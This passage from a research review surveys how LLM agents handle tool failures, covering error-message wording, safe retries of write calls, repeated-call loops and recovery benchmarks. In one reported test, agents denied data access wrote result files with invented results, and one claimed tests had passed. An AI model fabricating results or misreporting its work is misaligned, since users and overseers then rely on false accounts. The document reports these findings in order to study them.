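Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in recorded sessions of a coding agent, Qwen Code. The models did much worse there than in the synthetic scenarios, even with guidance. One model took the right step in 55.6% of cases under C3 and 51.1% under C2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another did so in 57.8% of cases under C3 and 45.6% under C2. Both scored 34.4 points higher under C3 than under C0.

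The scoring was generous, because the agent often made several calls at once and a response counted as right if any call was right. If responses that mixed the right call with others count as wrong, C3's advantage over C2 on the second model shrinks from 12.2 to 6.7 points and is no longer statistically significant. The 30 points also came from only six sessions.

For the third study, Woo and colleagues built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. This recovery layer has to detect a failure from flags and text, classify it and add the matching note. They then compared the engine with the layer on and off.

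On ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes tools fail during a task, the layer raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from transient faults, where their success rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. To pass these tasks, a model must call the failed tool at least twice, so ToolMaze's scoring closely matches the layer's guidance. On permanent faults, a model passes if it stops, even if it hasn't completed the original task.

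The layer's rules gave the right guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors, no guidance for 66.3% and wrong guidance for 3.9%. The wrong guidance always treated a permanent error as transient. A version that was given the type of every inserted fault did 16.8 points better than the layer with the smaller models and 18.5 points better with the larger ones, even though it put its guidance in the tool message. Identifying the error correctly may therefore matter more than finding the best place for the guidance.

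On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the layer made no measurable difference: scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Loud/Quiet compares the final state of a long task with the correct state, so a better decision at one step may not change the score. The version given the identity of each fault did no better, so poor error recognition is probably not the main explanation.

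The clearest change was in a small test with Qwen Code. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In some runs, the service always refused access because the agent had no token. Two models attempted six of these tasks each:

| Behaviour when the service refused access | Layer off, Qwen3-8B | Layer off, Qwen3-32B | Layer on, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
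| Reported the access problem | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Requests to the service per run | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Wrote a result file | 33% | 50% | 0% |

The agents had no access to the data, so any result file they wrote had to contain invented results. The reporting rates with the layer off are also too high, because they come from a keyword search. Woo and colleagues read the seven messages that had counted as reports. In one, the agent claimed that the tests had passed, and in another it only listed possible causes. Two more described the error but came from runs that had left an invented file.

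The same layer was less reliable when the service failed twice and then recovered. With the layer on, Qwen3-32B passed the tests in all six runs, up from three with it off, but Qwen3-8B passed in only two, down from three. The result for refused access is promising, but it comes from one agent and six tasks and needs a larger trial.

### When detailed feedback helps

An error message can also list the valid choices. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested this with 50 small text-based games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and separate software ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model read feedback and tried again, with at most four attempts.

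In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork from it, but the chest was already open. The plain error message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." The count starts at zero, so "Command 1" was the second command, "open chest". More detailed versions of the message quoted the rejected command and listed up to 12 commands that the game would accept. After reading the list, the model replaced "open chest" and won.

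| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in named fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the alternatives. Pointing out the failed command helped little, and named fields worked about as well as prose. Ray and Goyal also raised the limit from four attempts to eight on a subset of 15 games, but the number won with the plain error stayed the same.

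Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, got a different result with database queries. Their agents translated questions into Cypher, a language for searching databases of linked records. When a query failed, one version used a language model to write a detailed hint based on the database's schema (its record types, properties and relationships), while the other passed on the database's own error. Across 1,917 queries that needed correcting, the detailed hints led to an exact match with the reference result in 20.9% of cases, and the raw errors did so in 19.9%.

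Noticing the failure and trying again mattered more than the hint. The complete system scored 3.1% higher than a single attempt on a measure of overlap with the reference results. The gain was 12.3% if every query that needed correction was scored as zero without correction.

The two experiments differ in what information the model already had. In both versions of the Cypher system, the model correcting the query was given the schema. If a query used a function that doesn't exist in Cypher, an error naming that function was enough to show what to replace. A detailed hint mostly repeated information the model already had. In the game, a rejected command didn't reveal which commands would work, but the list did.

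Raw error messages also vary in how much information they give. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that models repairing their own programs fixed about 77% of name errors, which identify an undefined variable or function, and about 45% of assertion errors, which show only that the program produced the wrong output. Assertion errors may also be harder to fix for other reasons, so the difference in messages probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

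Two other studies fit this explanation. *Agent-Diff* (2026) found that agents recovered from parameter errors 21.3 points more often when they had the tool's documentation. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed different kinds of information from 65 detailed bug reports. Removing suggested fixes significantly reduced agents' success, but removing only the bug's location did not. This resembles the game result, where the alternatives helped much more than the location.

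For a billing tool, this suggests that an error about an unsupported currency should list the supported ones if the agent can't find them elsewhere. If they are already in the tool's description, it may be enough to say that the currency isn't supported.

The Cypher study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and its result doesn't rule out a small benefit from better hints. Its strictest comparison covered 214 queries from two models and could rule out only an advantage larger than 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. But *CypherGuard* (2026), a correction system tested with newer models, also gained more from the results of running queries than from any other component.

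Formal tool descriptions do not replace useful information. In a pilot with one open model, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) found that precise specifications reduced badly formed calls. However, the agent still chose the wrong actions and completed no tasks with any version of the tool descriptions.

### Wording that affects a repeated write

Advice that helps an agent repeat a lookup can cause a duplicate action when the call is a write. Woo and colleagues' first two studies used only read-only tools, and none of their studies measured side effects. Their recovery layer does not check whether a call is safe to repeat. Its published rules classify a tool result that begins "Error: request timed out" as transient. If that error followed Acme's $400 charge, the layer would send the agent a message to expect the same call to succeed on a second try.

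Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting this guidance to reads, idempotent calls and calls that the service protects against duplication. Before retrying anything else, the client should find out what happened to the original request. Xu and Wu's successful wording for rate limits was safe in their test because the service had rejected the first call before changing anything, but "call create charge again" would be bad advice after a timeout.

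In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues directly studied wording for write operations. In the first of two studies, a request to start an automated build, create an issue, publish a release or post a review comment timed out, and a lookup then found nothing. In the prompt, they warned that the empty lookup didn't make an ordinary retry safe, explained that a retry with the original idempotency key would be safe, and supplied that key.

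In some versions, Liu and colleagues added one line containing a second, invalid key. They changed only the description of that key. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version:

| Description of the invalid key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the invalid key | Left the matter unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
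| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The word "recovery" may have suggested that the second key was meant for this situation, even though the prompt explained that a different key gives no protection. The label worded explicitly so as not to recommend the key caused no unsafe retries, but it often led Luna to leave the task unfinished when a safe retry was available. That label and "Alternative key string" would look equally good if only duplicates were counted.

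Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three new phrases of each type. Luna reused the original key in 27 of 120 decisions with the "recovery key" phrases and in 113 of 120 with the neutral ones. Small wording changes within a type also mattered. Adding "not suggested for use" to "Unrelated key string" gave 39 correct retries out of 40, while adding "not an endorsement" gave 25.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reused the original key in all 40 decisions with every description in the first test, so the problem is not common to all models. Liu and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning setting off, and Luna might do better with it on. They inserted the invalid key deliberately and don't know how often agents encounter one in practice. Agents could encounter one if a tool result included a log of recent requests, each with its own key.

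In the second study, Liu and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the four options listed in the prompt: retry, stop, wait and leave unresolved. The prompt offered no key and did not explain that the lookup could be out of date or that the first attempt might still finish. At most, it included the line "Evidence contract: weak."

Terra and GPT-5.4 retried less often when "retry" was the first option, by 17 to 27 percentage points. With the "weak" label, for example, Terra retried in 38 of 48 decisions when "retry" was first and in 139 of 144 when it was elsewhere. Most of the difference came from the build and review-comment tasks, and its cause is unclear. Liu and colleagues don't treat the lower rate as better, because the prompt didn't include enough information for the models to judge the risk.

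The overall rate of unprotected retries is more worrying than the effect of order. With the label, Terra made one in 177 of 192 decisions, although it had made none in the first study. The comparison was not controlled, because the first study's prompt explained the risks and offered a safe alternative. Still, it suggests that a capable model may need to read what a tool guarantees before it is cautious enough about a timeout.

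Because RetryBench ends after one decision, it can make a model look safer than it is. In a separate test, Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in LIMBO, whose episodes are longer, it produced duplicates in most episodes with a late commit. The tasks and settings also differed, so the extra steps may not explain the whole gap.

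## Experiments on why agents repeat a call

A clear error message doesn't help if the model repeats the same call anyway. Two 2026 experiments on why models do this seem at first to contradict each other. In one, small models became more likely to repeat a failed call once the harness recorded it in the history, while in the other, a larger model became more likely to repeat a completed call once the researchers removed it from the history.

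### Copying a failed call

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small for an agent. Each test froze a simulated office task just before a tool call. Gumaan took the correct call, broke it in a known way, such as misnaming an argument, and measured how likely the model was to write the broken call before and after the history recorded its failure:

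G(*a*) = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C* + record)

Here π(*a* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes call *a* after reading history *C*, and the record is the failed call with its error message. G is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely, as intended. G was negative for all six models. Adding the record raised the failed call's average probability among four candidate calls, including the correct one, from 0.06 to 0.54.

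With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Almost all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. The Qwen and Llama models repeated the call in at most 3% of cases, so a large rise in probability often didn't change what the model wrote.

The models might have misunderstood the error, or they might have copied the call because its text was in the history. To test which, Gumaan kept the call in the history but replaced the error with the neutral reply "Call recorded." This version produced 83% of the increase in repetition. The real error message increased repetition slightly more, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second set of tasks, on repairing Python programs, the error made the models less likely to repeat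 the failed program, but this effect was much too weak to offset the copying.

Further tests support the copying account. Neither a longer error message that named the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of a repeat. Quoting the failed call inside the error message made a repeat more likely, as did recording the same failure two or three times. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the increase. A bare "[attempt 1 failed]" worked about as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text.

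Copying also made the correct call more likely, because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one. But copying raised the failed call's probability far more, so the correct call became less likely relative to the failed one.

### Why a clean restart did worst

If the text of a failed call encourages an agent to repeat it, deleting the attempt and starting again might help. Gumaan notes that earlier work by Zhanfu Yang recommended this because retries failed more often when the failed attempt was still in the history. Gumaan tested it with one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks, using greedy decoding and allowing up to six steps per task.

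| What the harness does with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it, with the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps it and tells the model not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces it with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps it but bans its exact text | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replaces it and bans its exact text | 33% | 7% | 4% |
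| Deletes it | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed call restores the history that led to it. With greedy decoding, the same history always produces the same call, so the model repeats the mistake until it runs out of steps. The 80% repeat rate is close to the highest possible here, because if an agent makes one good call and then fails five times in the same way, four of its five failures are repeats. Deletion should do less harm in agents that use random sampling, because the model might write a different call.

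Some of the forms Woo and colleagues tested also removed the failed exchange but replaced it with a note and guidance, so the model did not receive the same history again.

Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. As the model generates a call, the ban blocks the last token if the same call has already failed. In one task, the model had tried to save a converted distance by writing code where the tool expected plain text. Under the ban, it kept that mistake and added fragments of the error message as an extra argument. The model solved the most tasks when instructed not to repeat calls, but only four more out of 24 than with the standard harness, and the instruction's effect on repetition could be due to chance.

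Gumaan did not test writes, where banning or deleting failed calls could be dangerous. If the charge to Acme times out, a ban would block the safe retry, which is the identical call with its original idempotency key. Deleting the failed call would remove the only sign that Acme may already have paid.

### Summaries that lose completed calls

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied larger models and calls that had succeeded. They define a loop by comparing each step with all earlier ones. If *a* is a call, *o* is its result and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order, then the signature of step *t* is

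*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

and step *t* is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. A run counts as looping if it contains a single repeat, and the loop rate is the share of runs that do. This is a much lower threshold than the four identical steps that OpenHands requires. Like that rule, it flags legitimate status checks and misses repeated charges that return new charge numbers.

The main tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. Chen and colleagues then had the harness summarise the history whenever it exceeded about 4,096 tokens. The harness kept the task and the six latest messages, and the model replaced everything in between with a summary. The loop rate rose to 57.3% with this limit and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

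Llama-3.1-8B showed no increase, looping in 44% of runs with or without summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9% on the tasks long enough to trigger a summary. The limits were far smaller than the context windows of current models, so the effect may differ in size in agents that summarise much later.

To find out why summaries matter, Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose its next step. For each history, they sampled that step eight times with the latest completed call included and eight times with it removed. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when it was included and in 48.8% when it was removed.

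Losing the record of a call doesn't explain every loop. When the history was summarised, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still there word for word, close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history. Another 32.1% of runs repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Summaries that listed the agent's past actions helped little, as 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still looped.

### Whether to keep the record

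The two sets of results look less contradictory when we separate Gumaan's probability tests and task runs. The percentages in the table measure different things, so we can compare only the direction of change within each column.

| | Gumaan's probability tests | Gumaan's task runs | Chen and colleagues' removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Six models, up to 1.7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-8B |
| Who chose the call | The researcher | The model | The model |
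| Result of the call | Failed | Failed | Completed |
| Repetition without the record | 0.06 | 80% | 48.8% |
| Repetition with the record | 0.54 | 31% | 3.3% |

In both experiments where the model had chosen the call itself, removing the record of the call increased repetition. Only the probability tests found the opposite, and in those the researcher had written the call. The models were unlikely to make that mistake unprompted, so including it in the history could only make it more likely. A call that the model chose itself was already its most likely choice in that situation, and removing the record puts the model back in that situation.

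This explanation is an inference, since nobody has run both designs on one model, but another test by Chen and colleagues supports it. They varied the history given to Qwen3-8B for 150 points where it had looped. Given the history from before it first made the call, the model wrote the call in 73.7% of samples. Immediately after making the call, it repeated the call in only 4.9%. At the later point where it had looped, the rate was 16.5% with the record and 53.3% without it.

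Model size probably matters too. Gumaan found that copying was weaker in the larger model of each family. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan warns against relying on it. Copying already looks weak at 8 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues added a note that the model had proposed a call but not run it, Qwen3-8B wrote the call in 73.9% of samples, almost exactly as often as without the note. In Woo and colleagues' standard condition, the same model never repeated a lookup after a transient error, although the failed call was in its history and repeating it was the right step.

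Another possible explanation is that an agent repeats a failed call because it still lacks the result it needs. Gumaan's data offer little support for this in small models. The broken call became almost as likely when the history falsely reported that it had succeeded as when the history reported a failure. Larger models may respond more to the difference between success and failure, but neither experiment tested that.

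The evidence favours keeping some record of every attempt. For a very small model, a description of a failed call may work better than its exact text, although the difference in the task runs could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B did about equally well with either. At a separate set of 150 looping points, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record and 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result.

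### Why a model repeats a call it can see

When an agent repeats a call that is still in its history, a missing record can't be the cause. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem, models repeating the same text while reasoning through mathematics problems. Smaller models looped more, and so did models trained to imitate larger ones. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the model it had learned from, looped in 4%.

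To isolate a cause, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a maze with five paths leading from a junction. In the training examples, a walker at the junction took the correct path with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot distinguish the five paths splits the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most probable single step, so a model that always takes the most probable step repeatedly returns to the start. In general, an easy step keeps its probability *p*, while a hard step that is one of *n* options the model cannot distinguish gets only (1 − *p*)/*n*.

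Loops also occurred when no choice was hard to learn. A model that slightly favoured one path on its first visit to the junction tended to favour it on later visits too, so it kept making the same mistake. Repetition also reinforced itself, and actual reasoning models grew more confident in the repeated text as the loop went on.

For a tool-using agent, the easy step could be repeating a search, and the hard one could be working out what to do with the result. This is a conjecture, because Pipis and colleagues did not study tool calls, but a measurement by Chen and colleagues fits it. At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped, they compared the repeated call with the step that later broke the loop. The untrained model gave the step that broke the loop the higher probability in 49.6% of cases, about what chance would produce.

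*TIDE* (2026), which examines how agents improve during a task, adds evidence from more models. It treats a sequence of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state as a cycle, and counts the cycle as a loop only if the agent immediately repeats it:

Loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles ÷ all actions

An agent that moves left, right, left and right again has a loop ratio of 50%, because the first left-right pair could have been exploration and is not counted. This measure is more lenient than Chen and colleagues' loop rate, which can be triggered by one repeated step anywhere in a run. In an online shopping task, the loop ratio was 36.7% for Qwen3-4B and 5.7% for the 30-billion-parameter version. *TIDE* reports that larger models in a family consistently loop less, but on a grid puzzle called FrozenLake, the smaller model scored 32.0% and the larger one 37.7%. The DeepSeek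 and Gemini models had loop ratios close to zero on every task.

The models' choices were also less random during loops than at other times, which *TIDE* interprets as overconfidence. If so, asking a model how sure it is would be a poor way to detect a loop.

### Training a model on its own loops

Chen and colleagues used loops as training material. In one of their examples, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server, got the position "3,0", and made the same search twice more with the same result. The search would keep returning that position until the agent marked the server as visited, which it eventually did.

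DeLoop, their training method, turns such an episode into a preference pair:

1. The agent works through training tasks, and software flags every repeat of a call with the same result.
2. The repeated call, here the search, becomes the rejected action.
3. The first later step that is a different call and not itself a repeat becomes the chosen action. Here that is marking the server as visited.
4. Both actions are paired with the history from just before the repeat.
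5. Training makes the chosen action more likely relative to the rejected one.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard method that minimises

L = −log σ(β [log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)])

where *x* is the history, *y*⁺ the chosen action, *y*⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to it. Nobody has to label the right answer or judge whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from runs that failed.

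The table shows results on 300 new tasks, with summarising switched on except in the last column.

| Model | Loop rate before and after training | Tasks solved before and after | Steps per task before and after | Tasks solved by the untrained model with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 54.0% |
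| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 46.7% |

The two larger models regained most of the success they had lost through summarising. Qwen3-8B did not, although adding pairs from other kinds of tasks raised its success rate to 30.3%. That mixed version had weaker results in some other environments. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but the share of tasks it solved also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

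Training mostly taught the model what to avoid. At the 250 looping points, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 15.6% of cases before training and 6.0% afterwards, but it chose the recorded better step no more often. Instead, it declared the task finished in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%. Part of the improvement came from shorter runs, which have fewer chances to loop, but the trained model also looped less at the same point in a run. Between the sixth and tenth steps, repeats fell from 22.3% of its steps to 4.1%.

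The trained model also made fewer useful repeats, in which the same call returns something new (5.8% of steps, down from 10.6%). An agent that has to keep checking on a deployment might therefore stop too soon, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Blocking, reminding and reflecting

Without any training, a harness can keep repeated calls from running. Chen and colleagues built a duplicate blocker that, when an agent repeats a call, returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. Loops among executed calls fell to 5.7% of runs, about the same as with DeLoop. But Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it and 13.6% after DeLoop training.

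The blocker reduced tool calls but not model time, because the model still wrote each refused call in full and then read the warning. Runs with the blocker used 24.9 thousand tokens per task, slightly more than the 23.9 thousand without it, while the trained model used 12.7 thousand. Because the blocker compares calls and not results, it would also keep returning the old status to an agent waiting for a deployment. Combining the blocker with training cut executed loops to 1.3% of runs.

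This version of Reflexion, a method in which a model criticises its own work, had very little effect. The model wrote a critique whenever a detector found it stuck, but it still looped in 55.3% of runs and solved 24.3% of tasks. A simple reminder did no better. These results agree with Gumaan's finding that telling a model not to repeat itself barely changes the probability of a repeat, although the model here had 8 billion parameters. This experiment used one model and one set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether a reminder would help a more capable model.

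### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. In runs that used summarising, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of those with a loop and 68% of those without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in all six models they compared. *TIDE* also found that agents made slower progress on tasks where they looped more.

This association doesn't prove that loops cause failure. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that harder tasks provoke more errors and have lower success rates. Difficulty could also produce loops. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of hard mathematics problems and 13% of easy ones. An agent that is already failing may also run longer, which gives it more chances to repeat itself.

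For Qwen3-8B, the interventions suggest that loops were mainly a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The blocker stopped nearly all repeated calls from running, yet the model solved 25.3% of tasks, almost the same as before. The model still wasted turns on refused calls, but DeLoop removed most of those too, and success hardly changed. On 164 tasks that the trained model answered quickly, it solved 30.1% of runs in an average of 2.7 steps. The untrained model solved the same share in 13.0 steps, so the extra steps did not raise its success rate. Making the model's choices more random raised both the loop rate, to 63.3%, and success, to 29.3%, though that result comes from a single run of the 300 tasks.

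The gains of about seven points in the two larger models are better evidence that loops can cause failure, because a more capable model may make good use of the steps it saves by not looping. But training could also have improved the models in other ways, such as by making them more inclined to finish.

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) varied the feedback GPT-4o received while trying to open a simulated mechanical puzzle whose parts block one another. With accurate reports of each move's result, the model succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When the simulation reversed 40% of the reports at random, the success rate was 2.85 times as high, and the model repeated sequences of moves less often. The false reports can't have taught the model how the puzzle worked, so they may have helped by interrupting its loops. Zenkri and Brock offer this only as a possible explanation, because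 they did not control the loops separately from the false reports.

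## Benchmarks of recovery from tool failures

Benchmarks of recovery cover more models and more kinds of failure than the experiments on repetition, which mostly examined a few models closely. The benchmarks give an agent a whole task, make some of its tools fail on purpose and score how well it handles the failures.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use simulated tools for actions such as looking up a price, converting a date or sending an email. Each task runs once with working tools and four more times with a fault in a tool it needs. The fault is either visible, such as the error "Service Temporarily Unavailable", or silent, where the result looks normal but is wrong. It is also either temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. An agent recovers if it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route around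 a permanent one, or stops when no other route exists.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) inserts one fault into each run and measures separately whether the agent notices it, changes its next step and still reaches the usual end state. ToolBench-X, from *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026), includes only faults that an agent can get around. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing benchmarks and controls whether the right response is to retry, switch tools or stop. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) starts the agent partway through a plan that already contains errors. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) limits the number of steps, calls and retries.

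| Benchmark | Tasks | Faults | Agents tested | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze | 400, in five versions each | Visible or silent, temporary or permanent | Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recovery, task success and wasted calls |
| Loud/Quiet (Kraishan) | 24 | Timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter, wrong value | Six models: two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 | Noticing, changing the next step, end state and repetition |
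| ToolBench-X | 1,106 | Five kinds, all recoverable | Twelve models in the main test, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The final answer |
| Bench2Robust | Ten existing task sets | Six visible and three silent | Seven models, from Qwen3-4B to MiniMax-M2.5 | Task success, as the original benchmarks define it |
| ParaRecover | 10,626 | 14 kinds of error in plans and calls | 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | Task success and the quality of the diagnosis and repair |
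| ToolMisuseBench | 6,800 | Five kinds, including timeouts and rate limits | Three scripted programs | Task success and recovery within the limits |

None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, which Xu and Wu tested, so the scores don't show what the best current agents can do. They are more useful for comparing kinds of faults. ToolMisuseBench's published results come from three scripted programs, not language models, and each program solved 25% of the tasks. Adding rules for repairing faulty arguments raised the recovery score on timeouts from zero to 50%, but task success on timeouts stayed at about 50%, so a higher recovery score doesn't always mean more completed tasks.

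### A wrong price, step by step

One ToolMaze task involves cryptocurrency prices and share quotes. The agent calls a tool named get_crypto_price, which has a temporary silent fault. Zhu and colleagues compare a model that recovered with one that did not:

| | Model that recovered | Model that failed |
|---|---|---|
| What it saw | A corrupted price in a normal result, with no error | The same |
| How it read the result | Checked the price against other information and found that it was wrong | Accepted it as the real price |
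| What it did next | Called the tool again and got a valid price | Used the wrong price in its portfolio calculations |

Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate the corrupted results and told it to make the errors detectable by common sense. The instructions give a price of −$50 as an example.

A model can notice a fault and still fail, though. In a task with a permanent fault in a date converter, the failing model recognised that the output was corrupted but called the next tool anyway. In a smart-home task, the failing model passed a corrupted value to the tool that adjusts the temperature, so a read error caused an incorrect write.

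A silent failure could also cause a duplicate charge. One of Kraishan's faults removes an item from a list. Suppose Acme's charge times out and the agent sensibly lists the charges before retrying. If the $400 charge is missing from that list, the agent won't find it and will charge Acme again.

### Visible and silent faults

In ToolMaze, agents recovered far less often from silent faults than from visible ones. The table shows the average recovery rates of the nine models when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

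| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

The warning told the agent to check whether values were plausible and fields were present, and to stop if no tool could complete a required step. For temporary silent faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recovery rate from 8% to 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5% to 30%. But Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so they didn't measure how often it would make an agent distrust a correct result.

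False alarms are common even without such a warning. Kraishan found that agents reported a problem in 91% of trials with a visible error, 59% of trials with a silent one, and 27% of trials in which the call had worked. Another language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether it had noticed a problem, so a fault that the agent noticed but didn't mention counted as missed. This model agreed with a person in 86% of the trials that both assessed.

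Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result. It made no difference: they noticed 61% of silent faults without it and 60% with it. ToolMaze's warning may have worked better because it was more specific and because its faults, such as a price of −$50, were easier to spot. Kraishan changed numbers by 20% to 60%, which often leaves a plausible value.

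Agents can still finish a task after missing a fault. After a silent fault, Kraishan's agents reached the same end state as in a clean run 60% of the time. Two clean runs matched 63% of the time, so the fault had little or no visible effect on the end state. In Bench2Robust, Qwen3-4B passed 34% of tasks in which a tool silently returned a factual error, but 12% of those in which a call timed out.

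These results conflict with ToolMaze's mainly because the benchmarks score different things. In Loud/Quiet and Bench2Robust, a silent fault changes only what the agent reads, and the call still runs. If the agent closes the right ticket but gives the user a wrong balance, the end state is still correct. In Bench2Robust, a call that times out never runs, so the agent has to repeat it to finish the task. Silent faults are harder to notice and can make an agent's report wrong, but they may lower a score based on the end state by less.

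### Temporary and permanent faults

On ToolMaze, the average recovery rate is 81% after visible temporary faults, when the agent only has to call the tool again. It falls to 38% after permanent ones, when the agent has to find another route or recognise that there isn't one.

Kraishan's results support the same conclusion. The missing tool was the only fault that clearly changed the end state, which matched that of a clean run in 40% of trials. After timeouts and renamed parameters, the end states matched in 60% and 59% of trials, close to the 63% for two clean runs. Without the comparison between clean runs, a reader might blame the faults for differences that arise between any two runs.

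Kraishan explains the result for missing tools by saying that no retry can restore a lost capability. But Kraishan also says that each fault occurs once and that later calls behave normally. If this applies to missing tools too, some agents may have believed the error message and abandoned a tool that would have worked on the next call.

When faults are random, an agent that always retries may look skilful because the fault happens to disappear, while one that makes a reasonable choice may be unlucky. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by deciding in advance whether the original route will stay open, the agent must switch to an equivalent tool, or every route is blocked. They use the third case only in training, and the benchmarks they build on give no credit for stopping, so the published scores don't show whether agents stop when they should.

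### When the agent misjudges the fault

Every task in ToolBench-X has at least one way to reach the right answer, but the best of the twelve models tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51%. GPT-5.4 solved 45% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41%.

The models solved an average of 58% of tasks in which a tool returned the right value in an unexpected form, such as with a unit added, but only 26% of tasks in which something between the agent and the tool altered the call, for example by dropping an argument. In the second case, the agent may have written the call correctly and so have no obvious reason to change it.

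To find out why agents failed, Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 tasks. When a model failed a task, they gave it another attempt, either with a short hint about the fault or with ten more rounds and no hint. The hints raised the share of tasks solved by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, and the extra rounds by 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84% with hints and 52% with extra rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 78% and 54%.

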